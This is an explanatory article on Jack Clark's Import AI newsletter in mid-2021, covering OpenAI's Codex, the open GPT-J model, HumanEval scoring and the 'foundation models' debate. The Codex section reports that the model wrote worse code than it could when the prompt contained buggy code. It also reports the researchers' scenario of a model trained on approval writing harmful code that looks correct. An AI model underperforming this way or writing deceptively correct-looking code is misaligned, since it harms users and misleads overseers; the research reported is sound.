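# Import AI, July to September 2021: Codex, GPT-J and "foundation models"

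## The newsletter and its author in the summer of 2021

*Import AI* is a weekly newsletter in which Jack Clark, a former technology journalist and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarises and comments on new artificial intelligence research. Between 1 July and 30 September 2021 he published twelve issues, numbers 256 to 267. During those months, OpenAI, Clark's previous employer, released Codex, a model that writes computer code. Hobbyists were adapting GPT-J, a text-generating model that anyone could download, and researchers at Stanford University proposed the name "foundation models" for large general-purpose systems of this kind. It was also Clark's first summer writing the newsletter since co-founding a company in the field he covered.

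Clark says the newsletter's purpose is to make "an increasingly fast-moving technical world 'legible' to a large number ...". He thinks society stays more stable when fewer people are uninformed about the technology.

The newsletter's readership in 2021 is uncertain. *About*, the biography on Clark's website, gives a figure of 70,000 a week, but it mentions posts he held until 2024, so the figure is too late to use. *Newsletters*, a web page on which Big Kid Lab lists newsletters, reproduces an undated blurb with a smaller figure, "more than ten thousand experts". The blurb calls Clark a co-founder of Anthropic, so it dates from 2021 or later and is probably the better guide to that summer. Some journalists read the newsletter and asked Clark for quotes. One reporter, in an article linked from Clark's site, credits him as the person "who first flagged the paper in his weekly AI research newsletter".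 In *Import AI 259*, Clark repeats what he had just told the *New York Times* about AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

Clark began as a reporter covering distributed systems (software that runs across many computers) for the technology site *The Register*, then went to Bloomberg as, by his own account, the only neural network reporter in the world. He then moved to OpenAI, where he was strategy and communications director and later policy director. He gives no dates for these moves, but the newsletter's start can be estimated. Issue 52 of *Import AI* is dated 24 July 2017 (Clark, 2017), and counting back a week at a time puts the first issue at about the start of August 2016. Clark went to Anthropic in 2021.

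By his own account, Clark was a founding member of the AI Index, a yearly Stanford report that collects statistics on AI progress, and stayed with it from 2017 to 2024. He also sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US government, from 2021 to 2024. He used the newsletter to recruit for the Index. In *Import AI 269*, an issue from October 2021, he advertised for contractors at upwards of $100 an hour to help the Index find measures of AI ethics and alignment that it could chart from year to year.

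### How an issue works

An issue that summer had between five and seven items and a short story. Each item opened with a headline in plain language and usually a joke between ellipses. Clark then summarised a research paper or a company announcement, often under small headings such as "What they did", and quoted the researchers for much of the detail. A paragraph headed "Why this matters" usually followed, then the links. Some items were much shorter. In *Import AI 264*, Clark (2021) spent only a few sentences on a man in a *New Yorker* story about a cryptocurrency who had dismissed a recording of himself as probably a deepfake.

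An item in issue 263 about My Little Pony, the children's toy and cartoon franchise, is a clear example of the form. In the first half, Clark reports that an online collective, pone.dev, had trained GPT-J further on a large quantity of My Little Pony fan fiction so that it would produce convincing stories of the same type. He attributes this to the group, which "said" it had done so, and the only evidence he gives is links to two samples on Twitter. Under "Why this matters", he makes the much bigger claim that an era of "DIY AI" was starting, in which many people would adapt large models for their own purposes, "from the banal to the profane". This is a forecast that the samples don't prove, and the heading marks it as Clark's opinion.

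Clark doesn't always separate summary from opinion so cleanly. In *Import AI 265*, Clark (2021) covered a test of physical reasoning built on the game Angry Birds, in which human volunteers scored 0.828 for generalisation and the best program about 0.2. In the same paragraph as the scores, he writes that methods based on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) "really suck here". The same issue covers a paper by Clark and the researcher Jess Whittlestone, which argues that governments should monitor AI development. There he drops the two-part form, makes the case in his own voice and asks readers who work in government to get in touch.

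The newsletter also contains slips, as you'd expect from one person writing every week. In issue 263 he describes a Google model that turns plain-language commands "into natural language", when he plainly means code. The newsletter is useful for finding papers, but it doesn't replace reading them.

Clark was the newsletter's only writer until 20 September, when *Import AI 266* (Clark, 2021) introduced, as an experiment, a section written by Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and edited by Clark. Gupta's first piece was about NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of drug addiction. A woman was refused care after it gave her a high score because opioid prescriptions for her two rescue dogs were in her name. A week later, in *Import AI 267* (Clark, 2021), Gupta wrote about reports that Israel's intelligence service had killed an Iranian nuclear scientist using a remotely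 operated gun and facial recognition. His pieces focus more on harm to particular people than most of Clark's do.

Every issue ends with fiction, usually under the title "Tech Tales". Clark's "Permutation Day", in *Import AI 256*, is about a phone that plans its owner's day hour by hour. The owner asks it for a normal day, sees a friend whose phone had made the same suggestion, dreams of asking for more adventure, then wakes and asks for another normal day. A note after each story lists the ideas behind it, which for this one are recommendation algorithms and the appeal of reliability over novelty.

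### Pre-training, fine-tuning and GPT-3

Most of the important items from that summer concern language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its basic task is to predict the next piece of text.

To train the network, software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or bits of words. The network receives a run of tokens, such as "the cat sat on the", and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then looks up the actual next token and computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that token. If the next token is "mat" and the network gave it a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. At 0.5 it would be about 0.7, and at 1 it would be zero. The program calculates which way a tiny change in each parameter would reduce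 the penalty, adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions, and repeats the process on more text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token.

Pre-training means training a model to predict the next token on a huge and very mixed collection of text. Clark (2021), in *Import AI 260*, defines it more generally, as training "a network on a massive dataset to improve generalization on downstream tasks". Predicting the next token well requires grammar and a fair amount of factual knowledge, and the model's parameters come to encode some of both. This is why one pre-trained model can be useful for tasks its makers didn't anticipate.

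Fine-tuning continues training a pre-trained model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The pony model is one example. Another is Genji-python-6B, which Clark (2021) describes in *Import AI 261*. AI researchers made it by further training GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, on four gigabytes of Python code.

The difference in cost is enormous, and a rule of thumb shows why. Training takes roughly

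compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where compute is the number of arithmetic operations. (For each token, the prediction costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections costs about four more.) Baidu's dialogue model PLATO-XL, which Clark covered in October, had about 10 billion parameters and learned from about 100 billion tokens. That makes 6 × 10²¹ operations, and Baidu ran 256 Nvidia processors in parallel to get through them. Four gigabytes of code is on the order of a billion tokens, so a single pass over it with a six-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10¹⁹. The estimate is crude, but it puts fine-tuning at less than a hundredth of the work, which is how a group of pony fans could take part at all.

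Other developers measured their models against GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters alone fill 350 gigabytes, several times what the largest AI chip of the time could hold. GPT-3 also popularized a third way of adapting a model, which leaves the parameters unchanged. The user puts a few worked examples into the input text, called the prompt, and the model continues the pattern.

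OpenAI did not release GPT-3's parameters. It kept the model on its own computers and decided who could send text to it, an arrangement that Clark (2021), in *Import AI 262*, calls "a gated access regime". With OpenAI's permission, an outside researcher could study what GPT-3 wrote, but couldn't examine its parameters or retrain it freely.

By the summer of 2021 other companies had built models similar in size to GPT-3. Clark counted Huawei's PanGu in China and Naver's HyperCLOVA in South Korea, and in August he added Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a 178-billion-parameter model from the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs. Its performance looked much like GPT-3's in AI21's own published tests. AI21 had used 800 graphics processors for many months, though Clark pointed out that the number means little unless you know which processors they were. AI21 restricted access less than OpenAI did, with an automated sign-up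 form and no obvious waiting list, but it capped how much text a customer could generate and reserved the right to approve large applications by hand.

Baidu, meanwhile, had reached the top of SuperGLUE, an English-language benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), with a system that combined pre-training with a database of 50 million facts. Clark read this as a sign that Chinese laboratories were no longer just fast followers. So knowledge of how to build such models was spreading, at least among organisations with a great deal of money. But Clark rightly noted in October that "training multi-billion parameter models is still a rare thing". University labs and volunteer groups mostly worked with models that others chose to release.

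### Clark as an interested party

Clark was writing about his former employer, his former colleagues and his own company's rivals. He told readers so some of the time.

In issue 256 Clark wrote warmly about the art people were making with CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text, but did not mention that he had worked at OpenAI. Six weeks later, in issue 262, he covered a paper on CLIP's biases and its possible use in surveillance, and said it was "one of the last things I worked on at OpenAI". In issue 260 he disclosed one connection but not another. When the robotics start-up Covariant raised $80 million, he noted that much of its founding team came from OpenAI and added: "I used to work with them. Very nice people!" The next item covered Aleph Alpha, a German start-up that wanted to build a European alternative to OpenAI. Clark took its funding as a sign of "multi-polar AI", a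 field with many capable developers instead of a few, and listed other newcomers: Cohere, Anthropic and Eleuther, the collective behind GPT-J. He did not mention in the text that he had co-founded Anthropic.

The newsletter's own blurb named Anthropic, so it would be unfair to call the omission concealment. A regular subscriber would have known of the connection, but somebody who received a forwarded issue might not have. The omission is only one word in a list, but it matters because Clark went on to ask whether a multi-polar field would make it easier or harder for AI developers to coordinate, and he was helping to run one of those developers.

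The AI21 item is a harder case. Clark remarked on the company's "relative lack of focus on ethics" compared with OpenAI. His own firm, Anthropic, describes itself as an AI safety and research company, so he was criticizing AI21 in an area where Anthropic wanted to look strong. The criticism may well have been correct. He based it on AI21's paper and blog posts, which contained little about making the model controllable or safe, and he also quoted the company's co-chief executive saying that it took misuse "extremely seriously".

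Other items went against his commercial interest. In *Import AI 257*, Clark discussed a critique of the European Union's draft AI Act, which would have let companies assess many of their own high-risk systems. He agreed with the critics that the estimates of enforcement staff, between one and 25 people per member state, were dangerously optimistic. He expected companies to bend the rules by lobbying the bodies that write the technical standards unless the public sector became better able to measure AI systems. An AI company's policy chief who wanted light regulation would have had little reason to write that. There is still some reason to discount his judgments of competitors, but little reason to discount his summaries of papers, which readers can easily check through the links.

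### The issues, July to September 2021

There was no issue in the week of 6 September. The list leaves out issue 258, which would be dated 19 July based on the weekly sequence. The date for issue 263 is also inferred from that sequence. Three dots show where a long title has been shortened.

| Issue | Date | Title | Relevant items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 6 July | Facial recognition VS COVID masks; what AI means for warfare; CLIP and AI art | Art made with CLIP |
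| 257 | 12 July | Firefighting robots; how Europe's AI legislation falls short; … | Draft EU AI Act; US audit office on monitoring AI |
| 259 | 26 July | Race + Medical Imagery; Baidu takes SuperGLUE crown; AlphaFold and the secrets of life | Baidu's ERNIE 3.0; AlphaFold database |
| 260 | 2 August | BERT-generated headlines; pre-training comes to RL; $80 million for industrial robots | US plan for shared research computing; "multi-polar AI" |
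| 261 | 9 August | DeepMind makes a better Transformer; … a 6bn finetuned code model | GPT-J fine-tuned on Python |
| 262 | 16 August | Israeli GPT3; Korean GLUE; the industrialization of computer vision | Jurassic-1; Clark's CLIP paper; a Korean benchmark |
| 263 | 23 August | Foundation models; Amazon improves Alexa; My Little Pony GPT | Stanford report; Google's code model; pony stories |
| 264 | 30 August | Tracking UAVs; Stanford tries to train big models; … | Stanford's tools for training language models |
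| 265 | 13 September | Deceiving AI hackers; … why governments should measure AI progress | Clark and Whittlestone on monitoring |
| 266 | 20 September | DeepMind looks at toxic language models; … | Toxic output from language models; Gupta's first section |
| 267 | 27 September | Tigers VS humans; synthetic voices; agri-robots | Synthetic voices that fool people and machines |

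## Codex and GPT-J: a closed code model and an open language model

Codex is a family of language models that OpenAI trained to write computer code. Most programmers first encountered it through GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests the next lines of a program as the programmer types. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site for storing and sharing code, released a preview of Copilot at the end of June 2021. Howard (2021), in *Is GitHub Copilot a blessing, or a curse?*, wrote that Copilot felt "quite magical to use". He typed the name of a function (a small, self-contained piece of a program) and a one-line description, and Copilot wrote the rest.

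On 7 July OpenAI published the research behind the tool in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which described several early Codex models. Copilot ran on a separate production version, so the scores below do not measure Copilot's performance. On 10 August OpenAI invited businesses and developers to use an improved Codex through its API, which lets other software send text to a model (Axios, *OpenAI's Codex turns written language into computer code*, 2021). OpenAI did not release the model's parameters, just as it had not released GPT-3's.

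### Training on GitHub

Chen and colleagues started from models in the GPT-3 family with up to 12 billion parameters, much smaller than the full GPT-3. In May 2020 they had collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub projects. They removed files that looked machine-generated or had extremely long lines, which left 159 gigabytes of code, and trained the models on 100 billion tokens.

The researchers called this fine-tuning, but it took much more compute than the kind the pony fans could do. By the rule of thumb for compute, 6 × 12 billion parameters × 100 billion tokens comes to about 7 × 10²¹ operations, slightly more than the estimate for training Baidu's PLATO-XL from start to finish. Pre-training also helped less than the researchers expected. Models that began as GPT models learned faster but ended up no better at code than models that began from nothing, possibly because there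 was so much code to learn from.

Python programs are full of indentation, and GPT-3's system for splitting text into tokens handled long runs of spaces inefficiently. The researchers added tokens that each stand for a run of spaces of a given length, which reduced the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30%.

### HumanEval and pass@k

To measure the result, the researchers wrote HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. Each problem has the first line of a Python function, an English description of what the function should do, and unit tests (7.7 on average) that run the finished function on known inputs and check the outputs. One problem asks for the sum of all the odd numbers in even positions in a list, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12 (counting positions from zero, as Python does). The largest Codex model solved that problem in about 17% of its attempts,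 and an easier one, adding one to every number in a list, in 90%.

The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, where solutions to well-known programming puzzles are easy to find. They judged answers by running them because the usual alternative, comparing the model's text with a reference answer, works badly for code. Programs that look quite different can do the same thing, while changing one character can change what a program does. When Chen and colleagues tried a standard text-matching score on Codex's answers, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

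A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can attempt the same problem many times and write a different program each time. The score therefore has to say how many attempts the model gets. Suppose it writes *n* programs for a problem and *c* of them pass all the tests. Then pass@k is the chance that *k* programs, drawn at random from the *n*, include at least one that passes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

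Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. The fraction is the share of possible draws that contain only failures. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

If three of ten programs are correct, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30 for k = 1. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to draw five programs from the ten, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the score is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. From k = 8 upwards, the score is exactly 1, because only seven programs fail and any larger draw must include a correct one.

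Chen and colleagues used the full formula with 200 programs per problem. They warn that the simpler method, which here would take the success rate of 0.3 and calculate 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average.

| Model | Parameters | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | see below | 0% | near 0% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
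| Codex, small | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex, largest | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | 37.7% | 77.5% |

For the GPT-3 row, Chen and colleagues give 0% in their abstract, but the zero they plot is for a 12-billion-parameter GPT model, and the near-zero result at 100 attempts is for GPT models about the size of GPT-Neo, an earlier open model. They also give slightly lower figures in the abstract for GPT-J at one attempt (11.4%) and Codex at 100 (70.2%), but none of these differences changes the ranking.

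Training data mattered more than model size. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, did not build GPT-J specifically for programming, but about 8% of the model's training data was code from GitHub, which was enough to make it much better at programming than GPT models. A Codex model with a twentieth of GPT-J's parameters, trained on far more code, did slightly better than GPT-J.

Codex-S is a Codex model trained further on functions known to work. The researchers took about 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview-practice sites, and about 40,000 more from open-source projects, where they recorded each function's inputs and outputs while the project's own tests ran. To filter out bad problems, they had Codex try each one 100 times and dropped any it never solved.

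The figures for 100 attempts count a problem as solved if any of the 100 programs passes the tests. That measure is only useful to somebody who already has the tests and can run all 100 programs. A person using an autocomplete tool has no tests and wants one suggestion, so Chen and colleagues also tried picking the program whose tokens Codex-S had given the highest average log probability. This solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% for a single attempt and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose the program. Codex-S often wrote a correct program that this method failed to pick.

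### Where Codex failed

HumanEval problems are short, and some are about as hard as a simple job-interview question. On APPS, a harder benchmark that asks for whole programs, the largest Codex model solved about 4% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the competition-level ones on the first attempt. With a thousand attempts per problem, it solved 25% of the introductory problems and about 3% of the competition-level ones.

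The researchers also tested how well Codex handled longer instructions. They took 13 simple operations on text, such as converting it to lower case or removing every third character, and strung them together into descriptions of increasing length. Each extra step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a human who can program two steps in a row can generally program ten. In another example, the description asked for code that would add 3 to *y*, subtract 4 from both *x* and *w*, and return the product of four numbers. The code Codex wrote left *w* unchanged and multiplied only two of the numbers.

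When the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, which is its most interesting failure from a safety point of view. Telling it in the prompt to write correct code didn't fix the problem, and the drop in quality was greater for larger models.

This follows fairly directly from training the model to predict what comes next in real files, since a file with careless code at the top probably has careless code further down. Chen and colleagues call this misalignment, which they define informally as a system being "capable" of doing something its user wants but "choosing" not to. They are right to use quotation marks, because nothing in the experiment shows Codex deciding anything. But the distinction between misalignment and incompetence is real, as Codex wrote better functions when the code around them was clean.

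They didn't expect the behaviour to cause significant harm in 2021, but they expected it to persist, and perhaps get worse, as developers scaled models up. In a worse case they described, a capable model trained on users' approval might write obscure code that looks right even on careful inspection but does something harmful. They also worried about over-reliance, especially by beginners, who would be the least able to spot a suggestion that only looked correct.

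### What *Import AI* said about Codex

Clark wrote little about any of this. In the nine issues from 259 to 267, he named Codex once, in a headline in *Import AI 263* that introduced Google's 137-billion-parameter code model with the words "After Copilot (GitHub) and Codex (OpenAI)". In the item itself, he said that the model followed earlier work by the two organisations. Issue 256, which came out a week after the Copilot preview, doesn't mention Copilot. If he discussed the Codex paper at any length, it was in issue 257 or 258, in the fortnight after it appeared. From late July onwards, he wrote nothing about HumanEval, the finding on bugs or the opening of the API in August.

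Others in similar positions wrote more. The newsletter of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explained Copilot and Codex and noted that Copilot had already caused controversy. One of Clark's colleagues at Anthropic, who worked on language models, set out his initial reactions on 12 July in Musings on computer systems' *Some thoughts on GitHub Copilot* (2021). He stressed that they were personal and that he hadn't yet been able to try Copilot.

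Clark gave no reason for leaving out Codex. He may have felt too close to it, since it was a product of his former employer and four of the paper's authors, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, had since moved to Anthropic. He may also have thought that everybody else was covering it, though he wrote up AlphaFold in July while remarking that it had been "widely covered elsewhere". The omission was significant for a newsletter so focused on measuring AI.

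### GPT-J

Clark was much more interested in GPT-J. He covered its release in June 2021 in *Import AI 253*, describing EleutherAI as "an ad-hoc collection of cypherpunk-esque researchers". GPT-J was what people now call an open-weight model, so anyone could download its parameters and run it. EleutherAI also put up a web page where people could try it without downloading it.

GPT-J has six billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text. In EleutherAI's tests it performed about as well as Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold access to. It was therefore weaker than the full GPT-3, but its parameters take up only about 12 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card.

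By the rule of thumb, training GPT-J took about 1.4 × 10²² operations (6 × 6 billion parameters × 400 billion tokens), roughly twice the figure for Codex's training on code. The volunteers who trained it could not easily have paid for that much computing. They used TPUs, Google's custom AI chips, and Google supplied at least some of the computing time.

Clark found it "quite mysterious" that Google was helping outsiders to reproduce GPT-3-style models without really acknowledging it, and he asked whether Google's official policy was that such models should spread across the open internet. He expected to get some flak for asking. Two months later, in issue 261, he asked again after a developer of another open model said that its compute had come from Google's TPU Research Cloud. This time he guessed that Google simply wanted more people to use its chips, and he asked the company to say so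 if that was the reason.

Clark's question was reasonable. EleutherAI decided to release the model, but it would have had much less to release without Google's chips, and Google had not publicly defended its part in that decision. Clark's own firm competed with Google, but he would have had no obvious commercial reason to go easier on EleutherAI. He did so because EleutherAI had explained itself.

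EleutherAI explained the release in a post called *Why Release a Large Language Model*. It argued, roughly, that researchers outside the big companies can't study the safety of large models without access to one, and that withholding a model would offer little protection because well-funded groups could already build their own. Clark linked to the post and wrote that he might not agree with all of the arguments, but that it felt good to have them made public. He didn't describe the arguments or say which ones he rejected.

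The Codex paper provides some support for EleutherAI's first argument. OpenAI's researchers could test GPT-J on HumanEval because EleutherAI had released it, and outsiders could also retrain it or look inside it, which they couldn't do with Codex. The second argument is harder to judge. Companies in several countries were building models of GPT-3's size by then, but an open release lets anyone with a graphics card run a model, not just rich companies, and it can't be undone if it goes badly.

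Most AI researchers seem to have been cautious about sharing models. In issue 261 Clark summarised a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers by a team from Cornell, Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania. It found that 68% wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. While 84% thought researchers should share high-level descriptions of their work, only 22% thought they should share trained models. By that standard OpenAI handled Codex fairly conventionally, publishing the method and the test problems but not the model, and EleutherAI was unusual in releasing GPT-J.

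I wouldn't lean on the 22% too heavily.

The team ran the survey in 2019, before GPT-3 or GPT-J existed. Clark didn't say how many of the other 78% objected to sharing models and how many had no firm view.

Two items after the survey, in the same issue, Clark covered Genji, the Python version of GPT-J. He didn't connect the two, though Genji existed only because EleutherAI had done what most of the surveyed researchers did not endorse. Genji's makers used about a fortieth as much code as OpenAI used for Codex, and Clark reported no test scores, so readers couldn't tell from his item how good it was. Two issues later, he covered the My Little Pony model and used the phrase "DIY AI". By then companies were interested in EleutherAI's people as well as its models, and the German start-up Aleph Alpha had hired several people connected to the group.

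### What came after

OpenAI kept improving Codex after its first version. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a later version, code-davinci-002, at 47% on HumanEval with one attempt and 92% with 100 attempts. In March 2023 OpenAI withdrew the Codex models from general use on its API. Developers who had built on them had to switch to something else, while anyone who had downloaded GPT-J could keep running it.

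The same survey contains good evidence for Clark's "DIY AI" forecast. Its table includes a version of Code Llama, Meta's open-weight code model, that the start-up Phind had fine-tuned. It scored 69.5% on HumanEval with one attempt, well above the last Codex model in the table. HumanEval scores vary somewhat from paper to paper, according to the survey, but this gap is big. Phind had done much the same thing as the makers of Genji, but had started from a far better model.

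OpenAI later reused the name Codex for a software agent. A note dated 16 May 2025 on the web page for OpenAI's *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021), the original Codex paper, announces the agent, which runs on OpenAI's computers and works on many software tasks in parallel. The 2021 model completed a function and left the programmer to decide what to do with it, while an agent takes on a whole task, which can involve editing many files and running the tests itself.

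By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Clark still writes the newsletter and now covers the subject properly. In July, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 466* on MirrorCode, a benchmark of long programming tasks from the research groups Epoch and METR, and wrote in the headline that AI systems had completed tasks that take a week. He added "good!" after noting that the systems still couldn't solve the hardest tasks.

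## Foundation models and the question of who could build them

The pony fans and the makers of Genji could adapt GPT-J in 2021, but they couldn't have trained it themselves. In August of that year, researchers at Stanford University proposed the name "foundation models" for models that a few organisations build and many others adapt. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defines a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Self-supervision is training that needs no human labels, such as next-token prediction. The paper's examples include GPT-3, CLIP and BERT. BERT is a Google language model that learns by filling in missing words, and Google uses it in its search engine.

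More than 100 people wrote the Stanford report, which has 26 sections on subjects from robotics to law. Clark told his readers it was "worth skimming". The Stanford researchers wanted to name a change in the scale of the models and in the number of people building on the same few. They did not think the technology itself was new, since neural networks and self-supervision had existed for decades.

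"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" uses the word "foundation" because a foundation is unfinished and other people have to build on it. The word was also meant to suggest what happens to a building when its foundation is bad, and the paper says it is unclear whether the existing ones are trustworthy. "Language model" was too narrow, because CLIP also handles images. The paper also rejects "general-purpose model" because it loses the idea of being unfinished.

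### Emergence and homogenisation

Bommasani and colleagues organise the report around two ideas. The first is emergence, meaning behaviour that arises from training without anyone having programmed it. They see more of it in each period of AI. Programmers once spelled out how to do a task. From the 1990s, machine-learning programs worked that out from examples, although for photographs or language an expert still had to choose which features the program used. After about 2010, deep neural networks learned the features too, directly from raw data such as pixels.

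Whole abilities emerge in foundation models. The report's main example is in-context learning, GPT-3's ability to take on a new task from its prompt. Bommasani and colleagues write that nobody trained GPT-3 for this or anticipated it. Saying nobody anticipated it is a little strong, because in 2019 OpenAI had already got rough summaries out of GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor, by typing "TL;DR:" after an article.

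Homogenisation means that more and more applications share the same parts. Machine learning let many applications use the same learning algorithm, and deep learning let them use the same network design. By 2021, they were starting to use the same trained model. Almost all the best language systems were adapted from BERT or one of a few other models, so an improvement or a flaw in one of these models could carry over to every system adapted from it.

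GPT-3 had a flaw of this kind. When researchers asked it to complete sentences containing the word "Muslims", it produced violent language more than 60% of the time, according to Emerging Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021). A tutoring or customer-service product built on GPT-3 started with that tendency, whether or not the company that built it knew. The company could add filters, and the Stanford researchers accept that a flawed model may be tolerable with enough precautions downstream. But they called aggressive homogenisation "risky business" because a company can only filter for flaws it has found, and with emergent behaviour nobody has a full list of them.

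Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed that these were the two most important themes. His main complaint, in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), was that the Stanford researchers hadn't followed them to their logical conclusions.

### The argument over the name

Other critics disliked the name, and some disliked the whole project. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, told the Stanford workshop on 23 August that the models were "castles in the air". His written *Response on "Foundation Models"* (Malik, 2021) was milder. It called them "quite useful castles" and pointed out that his own group had been early to pre-train a vision model and then fine-tune it. He objected to treating language models as a template for all of AI. He thought intelligence develops when an agent perceives a physical world and acts in it, which a model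 trained only on text does not do. He also thought AI researchers tend to over-invest in the current method. He wrote that it made sense for Google to bet on large language models, but that universities should be trying many other things.

*Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, makes a broader criticism, arguing that a real foundation has to be reliable. Programmers can build on an operating system because it stores and retrieves their files correctly essentially every time. GPT-3 was nowhere near that reliable. Marcus and Davis gave it a story in which a thirsty person with a cold accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued, "drink it. You are now dead." BERT correctly completed "A robin is a" with "bird", but it gave the same answer for "A robin is not a".

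They also accused the Stanford researchers of assuming that such problems would somehow get solved, and of ignoring existing knowledge from linguistics, psychology and older branches of machine learning. Their essay mistakenly refers to GPT-3's "database of 175 billion words". GPT-3 has no such database, and 175 billion is its number of parameters.

The reliability argument was good in 2021, and the examples support it. Their predictions were less accurate. They wrote that foundation models were "lousy at arithmetic" and had no natural way to use a database, so the models couldn't even convert rupees into kroner. Developers later connected language models to calculators, search engines and databases, and by 2026 AI models were proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

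Bommasani and Liang (2021), in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, replied that they had never called these models the foundation of AI. They had chosen "foundation" over "foundational" to avoid implying that the models supply fundamental principles. The whole centre had debated the name for weeks and held a tournament whose other entries included "inframodel" and "pluripotent model". They told Malik that a model needn't be limited to text, and cited CLIP. This answers only half of his objection, because CLIP processes images but doesn't act on anything. They agreed with him that grounding in the physical world was important, and said that skeptics of the models also worked at the centre.

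The name "foundation model" also drew a political objection. In December 2020 Google had fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper criticising large language models. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told Emerging Tech Brew that the new name was "an attempt at erasure", since anyone who searched for it would not find that history. Percy Liang, who directed the Stanford centre, answered that the name implied no praise and that "in fact, they are shaky foundations". He and Bommasani later conceded that the new term might obscure earlier criticism, but argued that it also made the criticism more pressing, because a flaw matters more in something that others build on.

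The name caught on anyway. In June 2022, The Economist's *Huge “foundation models” are turbo-charging AI progress* described it as the usual term within the industry. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set reporting rules for "dual-use foundation models", though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Parliament wrote "foundation model" into its June 2023 version of the AI Act, but the final law, adopted in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models", which is close to the name Stanford had turned down. Stanford's definition depends on how developers train a model and what others do with it afterwards, whereas the Act's depends mostly on what the model can do, requiring it to show "significant generality" and perform many distinct tasks competently. The Act's definition suits a chatbot, which millions of people use without building anything on it.

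The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly thirty times the figure for GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens and so, by the rule of thumb, took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

### Clark on who gets to build them

Clark took little part in the argument over the term "foundation models". In issue 263 he put it in quotation marks and wrote that the models mattered mostly as a product of "the broader industrialization of AI", meaning that some organisations now had the machinery to put huge amounts of data, compute and engineering time into a single model. He thought the models revealed "very significant power asymmetries in AI development", and he wanted to "increase the number of actors that can work on them".

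Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford had made much the same case in more detail. Almost all the research on building foundation models had happened in companies, though the non-profit Allen Institute for AI was a notable exception. Outsiders could study a released model such as BERT and look for its defects, but they couldn't afford to train a different kind of model that might not have them. The Stanford researchers expected the barrier to keep rising until even start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic found it hard to compete with the biggest technology companies.

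Clark gave the workshop's first keynote on the day he published issue 263. The agenda from Stanford CRFM (2021), the new research centre, lists it as a half-hour talk called "What Has Happened, Where Are We Going, and Who Gets to Build Them". He had told his subscribers that he would concentrate on the centralisation of resources and power, and asked for comments. He then joined a panel with two people from Microsoft, one from Facebook and McGill University, and Steinhardt. Four of the five panellists, including Clark, worked for companies, which was consistent with his point about centralisation. The agenda introduced him as a co-founder of Anthropic, which he had not mentioned in the newsletter item.

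Clark covered two attempts to spread the ability to build models. One was Mistral, a set of open-source tools from Stanford for training language models, unrelated to the French AI company founded in 2023. In issue 264, Clark reported that the team had used it to train and release ten models, five the size of the smallest GPT-2 and five the next size up, along with snapshots saved during training. He compared this to a biologist handing over petri dishes of similar organisms with a record of how each one grew. Because the five models of each size differ only in their random starting point, researchers can check whether an odd behaviour comes from the method or from chance.

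But the larger Mistral models had only about 355 million parameters, and GPT-3 was nearly 500 times that size. According to Stanford's report, in-context learning had appeared only in sufficiently large models, so a university with small ones couldn't study it properly. Clark was suitably cautious in his headline, writing that Stanford was getting "ready to train" large models, starting with "some GPT-2 scale things".

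The other attempt was the National AI Research Resource, a plan for the US government to give researchers shared computing power and data. In issue 260 Clark urged readers to respond by 1 September to the government's request for advice. He argued that societies are more robust when power is spread more evenly, and that spending on compute had given a few companies much more knowledge than everyone else. Stanford had promoted a similar idea, a National Research Cloud, which would have benefited its own researchers.

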